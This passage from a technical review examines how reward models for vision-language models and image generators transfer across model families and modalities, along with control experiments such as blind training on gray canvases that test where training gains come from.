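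Human experts judged only the Qwen3-30B-A3B plans, and preferred the trained model's 70% of the time. The evidence for Llama and Gemma comes entirely from AI judges. On the Qwen plans, the majority of AI judges agreed with the majority of experts 69% of the time, so the AI judges are a noisy substitute for experts.

### Reward models built from VLMs

In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) broadly compared what goes into a reward model for models that handle images. They replaced a VLM's output layer with a small network that produces one score, and trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss. By default, they used about 200,000 comparisons from *MM-RLHF*, VLFeedback and an earlier dataset. The table below shows the accuracy of several backbones, with the two text-only tests on the right.

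| Backbone | *MM-RLHF* test | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | RewardBench (text) | RM-Bench (text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 83.0 | 73.8 | 66.4 | 75.1 | 66.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 83.7 | 74.8 | 67.7 | 84.0 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91.8 | 71.1 | 66.2 | 74.9 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 93.5 | 79.8 | 67.1 | 75.8 | 50.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 92.9 | 82.8 | 70.5 | 83.4 | 54.8 |

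On the *MM-RLHF* test, which has 170 pairs, the reward model built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores almost ten points higher than the one built on InternVL3-8B. Even the 3B Qwen model beats the 8B InternVL model, so the backbone's family matters more than its size on this test. On text, the InternVL-based model scores higher than the Qwen-based one, which does no better than guessing on RM-Bench.

The exact size of these gaps is doubtful because the two families may not have been tested on the same pairs. The Qwen scores on the *MM-RLHF* test fit 170 pairs, but none of the InternVL scores is possible with that number. For example, 142 correct pairs would give 83.5% and 143 would give 84.1%, but the table has 83.7%. All the InternVL scores fit a test of 153 pairs. Even if InternVL3-8B had been right on all 17 missing pairs, it would have scored 85.3%, and Qwen would still lead.

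The paper also appears to report the same configuration twice with different results. Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the default data scores 93.5 on the *MM-RLHF* test and 50.2 on RM-Bench in the backbone comparison, but 89.4 and 65.8 in the dataset comparison. InternVL3-8B scores lower than Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the *MM-RLHF* test and higher on RM-Bench with either pair of figures.

The ranking of backbones also depends partly on the training data. With more data, drawn from seven datasets, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's lead over InternVL on the *MM-RLHF* test shrinks to 90.6 against 87.8, and the two tie on VL-RewardBench at 79.9. On Multimodal RewardBench, where they had been almost level, Qwen leads by 72.6 to 66.7. InternVL keeps its lead on text.

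Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one dataset at a time. The table shows the share of comparisons each resulting reward model got right.

| Training data | Comparisons | Hallucination | Safety and bias | *MM-RLHF* test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 83,000 | 92.4 | 81.7 | 72.4 |
| MMPR | 2 million | 95.5 | 97.7 | 64.1 |
| Default mixture | 200,000 | 78.4 | 38.2 | 89.4 |
| OLMo 2 (text only) | 378,000 | 57.6 | 85.4 | 80.0 |
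| UltraFeedback, clearest pairs (text only) | 63,000 | 62.6 | 60.2 | 82.3 |

Each dataset leaves the reward model with different weaknesses. The default mixture gives the best score on the *MM-RLHF* test, probably in part because it contains *MM-RLHF* comparisons, but a reward model trained on it picks the wrong answer in most safety comparisons. Using that model as a reward on such questions could make a policy less safe. These weaknesses matter for reuse because a new policy may often make mistakes that the reward model can't detect, even if the original policy seldom did.

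Surprisingly, training on text-only comparisons produced a reward model that did better on the *MM-RLHF* test than training on two million multimodal comparisons did. Some of what makes an answer good is the same with or without an image, but a reward model may also be scoring the text without checking it against the image.

The final BaseReward is built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trained on all seven datasets, which total 2.8 million comparisons. It gets 81.5% of the safety comparisons right but only 50.3% of those about code, so it would be of little use for training any model to write programs from screenshots.

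### Training within the family

Zhang and colleagues then used BaseReward for reinforcement learning, but on only one policy, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They trained it by GRPO, with eight answers per question, on tasks with known answers, so that they could compare the learned reward with an answer check. They also tried a combination:

$$R(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ matches the known answer} \\ \sigma(r(y)) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

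where $r(y)$ is BaseReward's score and $\sigma$ the logistic function. A right answer always gets the top reward, and a group of eight wrong answers still gives a training signal. But if BaseReward gives a wrong answer a score of 3, that answer earns 0.95, almost as much as a right one.

| Reward used in training | MathVista | WildVision | LLaVA-Bench | Hallucination test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.8 | 48.4 | 82.3 | 43.1 |
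| Answer check | 63.1 | 46.4 | 80.3 | 46.3 |
| BaseReward | 60.9 | 54.0 | 84.0 | 45.4 |
| Both | 64.3 | 54.0 | 85.0 | 47.5 |

BaseReward helped most in conversation and slightly lowered the score on mathematics, while the answer check did the reverse. Together they gave the best or joint-best result on all four tests. This is evidence that a learned reward model adds something an answer check can't. A future test of BaseReward on another model family should include a run with BaseReward alone, because any gain from the combination might be due to the answer check.

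The policy and the reward model both come from Qwen2.5-VL, and RewardBench 2 found that even mediocre reward models work when the two share a lineage. Zhang and colleagues also trained a reward model from InternVL3-8B, for an ensemble. They don't report training the same Qwen policy against it, which would have repeated Malik and colleagues' experiment for VLMs, or training an InternVL policy against BaseReward, which would have directly tested reuse across families.

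Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, also used a single model family. Their reward model reads all the candidate answers together, so it can compare them, and scores them all in one pass. They built one from Molmo2-4B, a VLM from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, and used it to train Molmo2-4B with GRPO. The policy's WildVision win rate rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. A conventional reward model, which scores each answer separately, raised it only to 55.8% and lowered the LLaVA-Bench score by 0.8. Even within one family, the results of training can depend on the reward model's design.

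Yang and colleagues built a second reward model from Qwen3-VL-4B and take its results as a sign that their approach generalizes to other backbones. It averaged 65.1 on six benchmarks, compared with 71.2 for the Molmo-based one. The gap probably comes from the amount of data, because Qwen's results are almost identical to those of a version trained on 73,000 comparisons instead of 436,000, and the Molmo-based model scored 64.8 with 73,000. The comparison tests only whether the recipe for building a reward model transfers, since Yang and colleagues describe no policy training with the Qwen version.

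### Best-of-N across families

Best-of-N selection requires no policy training, so it is an easy way to test a reward model on many families. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *VisualPRM*, trained an 8B reward model that scores each step of a worked solution. With best-of-N selection, it improved the reasoning of VLMs from three families and four sizes. Even InternVL2.5-78B, nearly ten times as large as the reward model, gained 5.9 points across seven benchmarks.

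This is evidence that the reward model can be reused, since it can rank answers from several families well enough to be useful. If a lab can sample several answers per question from another family's VLM, it can use this reward model to pick better ones without retraining anything.

Training asks more of a reward model, because it can move the policy much further. Suppose the starting policy gives a particular answer with probability $\pi(y)$. Best-of-N can return that answer only if it appears among the N samples, so

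$$\Pr(\text{best-of-}N \text{ returns } y) \le N\,\pi(y)$$

Suppose the reward model wrongly scores a caption that names a nonexistent brand one point above every other caption, and scores all the others the same. If the policy writes that caption once in 10,000 tries, best-of-8 returns it at most 8 times in 10,000. A benchmark of a few hundred questions would probably not reveal the problem.

Training to the KL-regularized optimum with $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of that caption by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so the policy would write it about 69% of the time. Real training may stop well before the optimum, but each update still makes the overrated caption more common, which gives the next update more examples to reinforce.

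Small score gaps can also slow training without affecting best-of-N, as the work on reward variance showed.

In RewardBench 2, the Llama-based reward models were the best of the 17 at choosing among the Tulu model's answers and among the worst at training it. *VisualPRM*'s results across families don't show whether its reward model would train models from other families well or poorly. Testing this would require training at least one policy from outside the InternVL family against the reward model, then grading the policy by something other than that reward model's score.

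### Image generators

Researchers working on image generators have gone further in training several models against one reward model. These generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step to produce a picture. The generator is the policy and the reward model scores its pictures, so the results are more relevant to reward model reuse in general than to VLMs that write text.

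*HPSv3++* (2026) uses a single reward model to train generators of very different quality, including SDXL, FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image. It reports consistent gains on GenEval, which tests whether a picture contains what the prompt describes. The reward model builds on HPSv3, an earlier one trained largely on pictures from older generators. HPSv3 sometimes gave high scores to poor or off-topic pictures and low scores to the best pictures from newer generators.

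To extend its range, the team used Qwen-Image to generate six pictures for each of 185,000 prompts. Annotators compared pairs of pictures on how well each followed the prompt and how good it looked. After filtering, 212,000 comparisons remained. Both pictures in a pair came from the same generator, as they do in reinforcement learning. Pairs from different generators can be too easy, because a reward model may learn to recognize the better generator's style instead of judging the picture.

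Training on new comparisons can make a model forget old ones. The team therefore computed two gradients at each step, $a$ from the Qwen-Image comparisons and $b$ from the older data. When they pointed in conflicting directions, it removed the conflicting part of $a$ and updated the model with

$$a - \frac{a\cdot b}{b\cdot b}\,b$$

The remaining update is at right angles to the old gradient, so a small step along it barely changes the loss on that batch of old comparisons.

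A second stage of training used unlabeled pictures from several generators at different points in their reinforcement learning. The reward model now also estimates the generator's ability from the picture and takes the current training iteration as an input. This differs from applying a frozen reward model to an unfamiliar policy, because the reward model's training covered the intended range of generators and its score for a picture can change as the policy trains.

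Success on Qwen-Image is weak evidence of success on unseen generators, since all the new comparisons are of Qwen-Image pictures. A generator absent from both stages of training would be a stricter test.

A wider spread of scores doesn't by itself show that a reward model discriminates better, though *HPSv3++* treats it that way. As a generator trained, the standard deviation of HPSv3's scores within a group of pictures fell from 1.07 to 0.82, while that of the new reward model rose from 1.23 to 2.67. But the second stage explicitly trains the new model to spread its scores on unlabelled pictures, so some increase is to be expected whether or not the extra differences are correct. The pictures also become more alike as the generator trains, which should make real differences in quality smaller. Training for wider spread kept accuracy at about 77.5% on labelled pictures from the older dataset,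 which rules out obvious damage on those pictures but doesn't show that the larger gaps on new ones are right.

### Finished pictures and latent spaces

HPSv3++ scores finished pictures, but many generators work on a latent, a compressed array of numbers that a separate decoder turns into a picture at the end. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* describes DiNa-LRM, a reward model that scores the latent itself. It is built from a generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with a small network added to turn the generator's internal features into a score.

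The generator learned from noisy latents, so the team added noise to the pictures in each comparison as well. Noise hides details, which makes it harder to tell which picture people preferred. The model therefore becomes less certain as the noise increases:

$$\Pr(x^+ \text{ preferred to } x^-) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r(x_t^+) - r(x_t^-)}{\sqrt{2\,(k\,\sigma^2(t) + \sigma_u^2)}}\right)$$

Here $x_t^+$ and $x_t^-$ are the two latents at noise level $t$, $r$ is the score, $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and $\sigma(t)$ is the amount of noise. The team set $k = 2$ and $\sigma_u = 0.1$. With a score gap of 0.2, the higher-scoring latent has a 92% chance of being preferred when there is no noise, but a 58% chance at $\sigma(t) = 0.5$. Training therefore doesn't force the model to make confident predictions about details hidden by noise.

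Scoring latents saves memory and computing time because the system doesn't have to decode every picture and run a large VLM on it. But the reward model then depends on one way of compressing pictures, so the paper claims reuse only between generators that share a latent space, such as the Medium and Large versions.

The same numbers could stand for a completely different picture in another generator's latent space. The number of channels can also differ. SDXL's latents have 4 and Stable Diffusion 3.5's have 16, so DiNa-LRM, which reads Stable Diffusion 3.5 latents, can't read SDXL's. Finished pictures have the same format whichever generator made them, so a reward model that reads pixels can score pictures from SDXL, FLUX.1-dev or a camera without modification, although it may score unfamiliar ones badly, as HPSv3 did.

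A lab could get around the latent-space barrier by decoding another generator's latent into a picture, encoding that picture into the latent space of Stable Diffusion 3.5, and scoring the result. This would give up much of the saving that motivated the design, and the reward model might still be unreliable on the new generator's pictures.

Text, like a finished picture, can be scored whichever model produced it, because any VLM's answer can be turned back into words and split up again by the reward model's own tokenizer. The shared tokenizer in the RewardBench 2 training runs was therefore convenient but not essential. Goel and colleagues' Qwen grader scored plans from Llama and Gemma despite their different tokenizers. A VLM reward model such as BaseReward could likewise score an InternVL model's answers, but it is not yet known whether training on those scores would improve the InternVL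 model.

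## From text training to image tasks and back

Text is much easier to collect than questions about images, so several teams have trained VLMs on text alone and then tested them with images. Text training can plausibly improve reasoning habits, such as working through a calculation step by step before answering, and these could carry over to image tasks. It is harder to see how it would improve visual judgement, the ability to tell what is in an image and whether an answer fits it. The vision encoder receives no input during text training and so learns nothing.

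### Reasoning learned from text

*Magistral* (2025) describes Mistral's first reasoning models. Mistral built Magistral Medium by training Mistral Medium 3, which accepts images, on about 38,000 mathematics problems and 35,000 programming problems, all in text. The training used a variant of GRPO with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. Answers in the right format earned 0.1 and correct ones another 0.9, with small adjustments for length and language.

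| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (text mathematics) | 26.8 | 73.6 |
| MMMU (exam questions with images) | 65 | 70 |
| MMMU-Pro, standard version | 53.5 | 57.9 |
| MMMU-Pro, vision version | 40.1 | 52.1 |
| Function calling (text) | 87.2 | 87.4 |
| Instruction following (text) | 86.8 | 87.4 |

For the three image tests, the paper gives only the final score and the gain, so the "before" column is calculated from those. The paper also includes results for MathVista, which tests mathematics with images, but does not state a gain. It reports no regression on "most benchmarks", so at least one score may have fallen. Scores for function calling and instruction following barely changed.

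In the vision version of MMMU-Pro, the question is part of a screenshot or photo. The encoder had no part in the training, which suggests that the 12-point gain there has a cause other than better perception. The starting model may have reasoned less when the question arrived as a picture. *Magistral* reports that the trained model applied its long reasoning to all kinds of image questions and improved most on science questions that need textual reasoning.

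*Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) post-trained Gemma3-12B on text reasoning data. The model improved on two image benchmarks that require reasoning but gained little or nothing on K-Viscuit, whose questions are mostly factual. This is consistent with reasoning habits transferring from text to images, although K-Viscuit tests knowledge as well as visual perception.

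A better way to separate the two is to present the same problem once as a diagram and once as a written description with the same information. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) did this before and after training. Supervised fine-tuning on text mainly improved scores on written problems, and subsequent reinforcement learning with images mainly improved perception. Without the text stage, the same kind of reinforcement learning brought only modest gains on both versions.

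Text training doesn't always transfer to image tasks without preparation. *VOLD* (2025) trains a VLM on text with GRPO and also teaches it to imitate the reasoning of a text-only teacher model. It finds that the training transfers to images only if the VLM's answers are first brought close to the teacher's, so here too the effect of training depends on the starting policy.

### Video and audio

Few comparable tests use video and audio. In the most detailed, *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models that take text, images, audio and video. They first asked the models simple questions about single facts in a video, then combined facts that all nine had got right into questions needing two or three steps. Accuracy on these was only 64% and 62%, so many of the failures came from combining facts rather than from missing them.

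The team then trained several models on text alone, with supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO on multiple-choice questions. The table shows averages over nine audio-visual reasoning scores.

| Model | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After GRPO | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 37.2 | 38.5 | 44.9 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 39.8 | 39.9 | 49.4 | 9.6 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 37.6 | 38.4 | 40.8 | 3.2 |
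| Gemma-4-E4B | 39.0 | 39.9 | 44.1 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B | 50.5 | 53.1 | not run | 2.6 |

The recipe helped both families, but the Qwen2.5 models gained more than the Gemma models. Cheng and colleagues also take the result for Qwen3-Omni-30B as support for transfer across sizes, but that result depends on a single score. The model's score on one of the three parts of SocialOmni, a test of social understanding, rose by 26.9 points, while its other eight scores fell by about 0.5 points on average. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B improved much more broadly. All nine of its scores rose, and the average gain is 6.1 points even without the two largest increases.

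The team also trained a copy of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on audio-visual data. It reached 47.4, two points below the text-trained copy, and took more than twice as many GPU hours. The supervised data in the two runs came from different sources, so modality may not explain the whole difference. The "text-only" questions also came from written scripts in a video dataset, which may have made them unusually close to the test. When a text-only model invented all the training material instead, the gain was 7.7 points rather than 9.6, so most of the benefit doesn't require collecting videos.

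However, text training made perception worse. A short stage of audio-visual reinforcement learning brought perception back above its starting level and kept 93.5% of the reasoning gain, measured as a geometric mean across the nine scores.

The team also looked for this split in the training gradients of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. They took a small update meant to improve reasoning and removed the component that would also have changed the loss on perception questions. The remaining update kept 82% of the original's effect on reasoning. Training can therefore improve perception and reasoning partly independently, at least over one small step from one starting model.

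### Text preferences for judging images

All of these experiments use known answers, so they don't show whether preferences also transfer from text. BaseReward reported results with text-only data that suggested some do, but it didn't train a policy on those preferences.

In *RoVRM* (2025), Wang, Gan and colleagues built a reward model from LLaVA-1.5-7B and trained it in three phases with a ranking loss. It learned first from text comparisons, then from image comparisons with a caption in place of each image, and finally from comparisons with the images themselves. The caption phase introduces the image task while the input is still text. AI judges rather than people supplied both the text and the image comparisons.

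Some text preferences conflict with what makes a good answer about an image. To filter them out, the team calculated how each comparison would change the reward model's weights and kept the ones whose effect was most similar to that of the next phase's data. Training on about 20,000 text comparisons worked better than training on 40,000.

The policies then trained by reinforcement learning against either this reward model or one trained only on image comparisons.

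| Policy | Reward model | LLaVA-Bench | Answers with hallucinations, MMHal-Bench (%) | Objects covered, AMBER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 66.7 | 55.0 | 50.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Images only | 72.8 | 53.2 | 49.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Text, captions, images | 78.3 | 48.9 | 48.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | None | 75.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Images only | 78.2 | 50.0 | 41.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Text, captions, images | 81.7 | 43.8 | 47.7 |

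This adds a second comparison of 7B and 13B models with a learned reward, after LLaVA-RLHF. The three-phase reward model was better at both sizes on the first two measures. The 7B policy gained more on LLaVA-Bench, while the 13B policy's hallucinations fell more. After training, both policies mentioned slightly fewer of the objects in the pictures, so they may hallucinate less partly because they say less.

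A reward model trained first on text preferences and then on 5,000 image comparisons performed about as well as the image-only reward model trained on 83,000. Without any image comparisons, the results were worse, particularly in reinforcement learning. Text can replace much of the image data, but a reward model still needs some image examples to learn how an answer should relate to a picture. Both policies are LLaVA-1.5 models, so the experiment doesn't test whether this holds for another family.

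### Reinforcement learning for the reward model itself

Several of the same researchers later scaled up the idea. In *MSRL*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) train a generative reward model, which reads two answers, writes out its reasoning and picks the better one. Because the preferred answer is already known, they can train the reward model with verifiable rewards. It gets one point for picking the right answer and one for using the right format.

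The training has three stages:

1. The model learns the format from 40,000 text examples with written reasons, then trains by GRPO on 400,000 text comparisons. The vision encoder and connector stay frozen.
2. It trains on about 20,000 comparisons in which captions replace images and videos. It also writes several judgements of each captioned example, and the team picks a confident one that agrees with the majority. The model then learns to produce that caption and judgement from the actual image or video.
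3. It trains by GRPO on about 20,000 comparisons with the original images and videos.

The reported gain in accuracy on VL-RewardBench differs between versions of the paper. In the abstract of the conference version, Wang and colleagues report a rise from 68.5% to 74.8%, or 6.3 points. Another version gives a rise from 66.6% to 75.9%, or 9.3 points, which matches its results table for the 8B model.

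Neither figure isolates the effect of text. The baseline learned from the same multimodal comparisons by ordinary supervised training and wrote no reasoning, so *MSRL* adds reasoning and reinforcement learning as well as text data. The 8B run without the first stage is a closer comparison. It reached 68.8% instead of 75.9%, but it also lost the examples that teach the model how to reason about a comparison. Leaving out the last stage lowered accuracy less, to 72.6%, but the model had already seen images in the second stage.

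Wang and colleagues trained models with 1B, 4B, 8B and 14B parameters and say that larger ones benefit more from text. The detailed results for the 4B and 8B models don't show this, since their gains on VL-RewardBench are 9.2 and 9.3 points. All four models are from the InternVL3.5 family, so other families remain untested.

It is also unclear which ability improved. If training on text mainly improved reasoning, comparisons about hallucinations should gain least, because judging them requires looking closely at the image. They did gain least at 8B, rising 3.7 points while general questions rose 18.2. At 4B, however, they rose 15.1 points and general questions only 5.8.

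The 8B reward model improved on video too, from 80.6% to 85.5% when judging answers about videos and from 68.3% to 81.4% on one test of generated videos. Its training included video comparisons, so this isn't transfer from text or images to an unseen modality. The paper measures only the reward model's accuracy and trains no policy with it, and the RewardBench 2 experiments showed that a more accurate reward model can be worse to train with.

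### Merging a text reward model into a VLM

A lab may be able to skip the multimodal training. In *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) combined the weights of an existing text reward model, an 8B model from the Tulu project, with those of an existing VLM, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct. Both models descend from the text model Llama 3.1 8B.

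Call the weights of that shared ancestor $\theta_0$. The first step is to subtract them from the matching layers of each descendant, which leaves what each one learned after they separated:

$$\tau_{\text{VLM}} = \theta_{\text{VLM}} - \theta_0, \qquad \tau_{\text{RM}} = \theta_{\text{RM}} - \theta_0$$

The second step adds both sets of changes back to the ancestor, scaled by a number $\lambda$:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \lambda\,(\tau_{\text{VLM}} + \tau_{\text{RM}})$$

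Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the ancestor, 0.53 in the VLM and 0.46 in the reward model. With $\lambda = 1$, the merged weight is $0.50 + 0.03 - 0.04 = 0.49$. A variant called DARE first sets a random share of the changes to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate, which reduces interference between the two models' changes. Finally, the team attached the VLM's vision encoder and connector and the reward model's scoring layer, producing a model that takes an image and an answer and outputs a score.

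Common ancestry matters because what a weight does depends on the weights around it. In two networks trained from different random starts, weights in the same position can do unrelated jobs, so adding the changes together would probably damage both. Two models trained from the same base mostly keep the same arrangement. The layers must also have the same dimensions. A lab therefore can't use this method to put a Llama reward model into a Qwen-based VLM. *DRIFT* (2025), which uses a text-only reasoning model to guide the fine-tuning of a VLM, also works with two models from the same base.

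The table shows the merged model that did best on VL-RewardBench. In the other three tests, each scorer chose among eight answers from the same Llama VLM.

| Scorer | VL-RewardBench | TextVQA | MMMU-Pro, standard | MMMU-Pro, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0 | 48.2 | 29.2 | 18.4 |
| The VLM, prompted to judge | 42.9 | 46.4 | 28.8 | 19.8 |
| The text reward model | 38.9 | 42.6 | 29.8 | 21.4 |
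| The text reward model with a caption | 43.8 | 43.2 | 30.9 | 23.4 |
| Merged model | 59.7 | 58.8 | 30.3 | 22.4 |
| Merged model without the image | 44.5 | 36.2 | 32.1 | 20.8 |

On VL-RewardBench, the merged model scored far higher than the VLM and the text reward model it was made from. Both of those scored below chance, however, and the merged model was only 9.7 points above chance. The improvement was largest on comparisons about hallucinations, where the VLM scored 38.4, the text reward model 31.4 and the merged model 61.7.

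Removing the image shows where the merged model uses visual judgement. Its score dropped by 15 points on VL-RewardBench and by 23 on TextVQA, which asks about writing in pictures. On the standard version of MMMU-Pro, it did slightly better without the image. Its advantage over a random choice there is small and seems to come from the text reward model's preference for coherent reasoning.

Li and colleagues tested only Llama models, in one pair of sizes, and did not use reinforcement learning. Llama may also be an easy case because its developers kept the language model frozen while they trained the layers that bring in the image, so merging the language layers leaves most of the image-processing components unchanged. In Qwen2.5-VL, the language layers learned to interpret images, and merging could disrupt that ability.

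### What image training does to text

Training on image tasks can make a model worse at text tasks. In *Vision-SR1*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO on 47,000 image questions with known answers. The model first describes the image, then answers the question. It then answers again using only the question and its own description, and earns an extra reward if it is still correct. They compared this method with training on the answer reward alone and tested both models on text tasks.

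| Model and training | MATH-500 | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before | 65.2 | 78.5 | 34.3 | 15.1 |
| 3B, answer reward | 66.0 | 82.2 | 47.7 | 23.1 |
| 3B, Vision-SR1 | 68.6 | 83.2 | 48.1 | 23.2 |
| 7B, before | 73.4 | 86.0 | 33.4 | 17.1 |
| 7B, answer reward | 68.2 | 85.5 | 53.4 | 26.7 |
| 7B, Vision-SR1 | 70.8 | 87.6 | 56.1 | 26.3 |

The losses occur only in mathematics at 7B. On the 500 problems in MATH-500, the 7B model's score fell by 5.2 points, or 26 problems, with the answer reward and by half as much with Vision-SR1. That difference of 13 problems could easily be chance. At 3B, both mathematics scores rose. Li and colleagues suggest that the second pass protects text skills because the model practises reasoning without an image.

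The large gains on the two general-knowledge tests also call for caution. Before training, the 7B model scored lower than the 3B model on MMLU-Pro, which suggests that it was losing points for something other than knowledge, perhaps the format of its answers. Training could have fixed that without improving its reasoning.

Vision-SR1 is meant to improve visual judgement, which the paper measures directly with the language shortcut rate. This is the share of questions that a model answers correctly even though its description of the image doesn't contain enough information for another AI model to do so. At 7B, the paper reports an average rate of 9.8% with the extra reward and 10.1% without it, but the seven rates behind those averages come to 8.7% in both cases. The extra reward still raised the model's average on the image benchmarks from 50.7 to 52.2. The measure is imperfect because a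 model can use a detail that it saw but left out of its description.

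## Control experiments that ask where the gain comes from

A paper on multimodal training usually reports a gain and offers an explanation, for example that the reward taught the model to attend more closely to the image. Running the recipe on a second model family tests whether the gain recurs but not whether the explanation is right, because anything else that could have produced the gain in the first model could also produce it in the second.

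Suppose a lab's method raises the scores of a Qwen model and an InternVL model by 6 points each. The lab then repeats both runs with every training image replaced by a blank, and each model still gains 5 points. Better visual perception then accounts for perhaps one point of each gain. The result on the second family shows only that both models benefit from something else, such as practice at finishing a calculation. Similarly, if a model gains nearly as much when answers are rewarded at random, the gain is weak evidence for the paper's proposed reward.

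The experiments below replace or modify verifiable rewards, so none of them isolates what a learned reward model contributes.

### Blind training

Ye and colleagues ran an unusually full set of these controls on a VLM. They froze the vision encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-3B and trained the model by GRPO for 100 steps on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, rewarding correct answers. One arm used the real diagrams, and the others used a caption of each diagram, a plain gray canvas or no image. The last two are forms of blind training, in which the model gets no visual information. The table shows averages over three runs.

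| Training input | Accuracy with real test images (%) | Gain (points) | Share of the real-image gain | Accuracy with no test image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 17.5 | – | – | 6.8 |
| Real images | 41.3 | 23.8 | 100% | 10.4 |
| Captions | 34.6 | 17.1 | 72% | 10.5 |
| No image | 31.2 | 13.7 | 57% | 11.2 |
| Gray canvases | 30.0 | 12.5 | 52% | 10.0 |

At 7B, training on gray canvases gave 78% of the gain from training on real images, with a 95% interval from 64% to 92%. The team ran each arm once at this size.

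The blind-trained models still need the diagram to answer, since without it they score about 10%, hardly better than before training. They could already use diagrams to some extent, and training improved something else that helps when a diagram is present. A drop in score when a tester removes the image therefore shows that the model uses the image, but not that it learned to do so during training.

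Learning the expected answer format can't explain all of this. On 497 of the 601 test questions, the untrained model already gave an answer that the scoring program could extract, and on those questions gray-canvas training still produced 51% of the real-image gain. The shares don't cleanly separate visual from non-visual learning, because a model that can't see the diagram gets fewer answers right and so has fewer groups it can learn from. The blind runs may therefore understate how much of the real-image gain is non-visual.

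To find out what had improved, Ye and colleagues built tests from pairs of pictures that share a question but have different correct answers. The model scores only if it gets both right, so a model that ignores the picture scores zero. In one test, the model has to read the value of a point marked on a plot. In another, which tests grounding, the point is only named, so the model has to find it before reading its coordinate.

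On the marked points, the 3B model improved by 14.3 percentage points when trained with real images and by 13.8 when trained with gray canvases. On grounding, it gained 1.8 points with real images, too little to distinguish from zero, and lost 2.8 with gray canvases. Training made the model better at reading a value once the location was marked, and almost none of that improvement came from the content of the training images.

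The 7B model learned something from the diagrams. Its grounding score rose by 3.5 points after training with the real diagrams and by 1.2 after blind training, which replaced them with gray canvases. Only the first gain is clearly above zero. But blind training reproduced a larger share of the benchmark gain at 7B than at 3B, so judging by the benchmark alone, the larger model would seem to have learned less from the diagrams.

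The three gray-canvas runs at 3B, which were blind to the images, also failed on many of the same grounding pairs. Each lost 45 to 51 pairs that the untrained model had solved, and all three lost the same 39, compared with the one or two expected by chance. The three runs all missed the same 40 pictures in these pairs, and on 39 of them they gave the same wrong answer, often the correct number plus one or with its sign flipped. For 29 of those 39 pictures, at least one model trained on real images made the same mistake. These errors seem to come from the starting model and the questions, so another model family might make different errors and lose different pairs.

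### When the benchmark rises and grounding falls

Keeping the images in training doesn't guarantee that a model retains its visual skills. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on real diagrams in two 400-step runs, this time also updating the vision encoder.

| Step | Benchmark, run 1 (%) | Grounding, run 1 (%) | Benchmark, run 2 (%) | Grounding, run 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5 | 45.5 | 17.5 | 45.5 |
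| 100 | 43.1 | 47.7 | 42.8 | 46.5 |
| 200 | 48.3 | 45.0 | 49.6 | 44.7 |
| 300 | 46.4 | 44.0 | 44.9 | 40.0 |
| 400 | 43.6 | 40.7 | 45.3 | 41.3 |

By the end, both models scored more than 25 points higher on the benchmark than at the start, but more than 4 points lower on grounding. The benchmark score can also stay steady while many individual answers change. Between steps 100 and 400, the first model had a net gain of only three correct answers, but 137 of its 601 answers switched between right and wrong.

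The cause is uncertain because these runs differed from the 100-step ones in length, the trainable encoder, the choice of training questions and the reward. The result gives labs that train for a long time or unfreeze the encoder a reason to measure grounding separately, but it isn't evidence that either change causes the damage.

### Questions that require looking

Ye and colleagues' explanation for both results is that if a model can often earn the reward from a problem's text alone, training can strengthen ways of answering that don't use the image. They therefore made training questions that a model can't answer without the image but can sometimes answer with it.

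Each question pairs a plot of labelled points with text such as "Consider the point with the smallest $y$-coordinate. What is its $x$-coordinate?" In one scene the lowest point, K8, lies at (−1, −1). In a twin scene, K8 lies at (6, −1), so the answer changes from −1 to 6 while the text stays the same. Because the text doesn't name K8, the model has to find the target itself, a skill the paper calls discovery. Some training questions ask only for the label of the lowest point. Without images, the untrained 7B model got 133 of 46,080 attempts right, or 0.3%.

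The team trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,880 such questions about scenes with 8 or 12 points, using ordinary GRPO with the reward split equally between correctness and format. On new scenes with 20 points, target-finding accuracy rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 steps and 87.5% after 100. The encoder stayed frozen, so the language model learned to make better use of the same image vectors.

The controls below ran for 30 steps, and the accuracies are averages over three or four runs.

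| Training input | Correct training answers at step 30 | Target-finding accuracy, 20-point scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 42.5 |
| Real images | 97–99% | 74.6 |
| Real images plus captions | 97–99% | 54.5 |
| Gray canvases | 2–5% | 39.3 |

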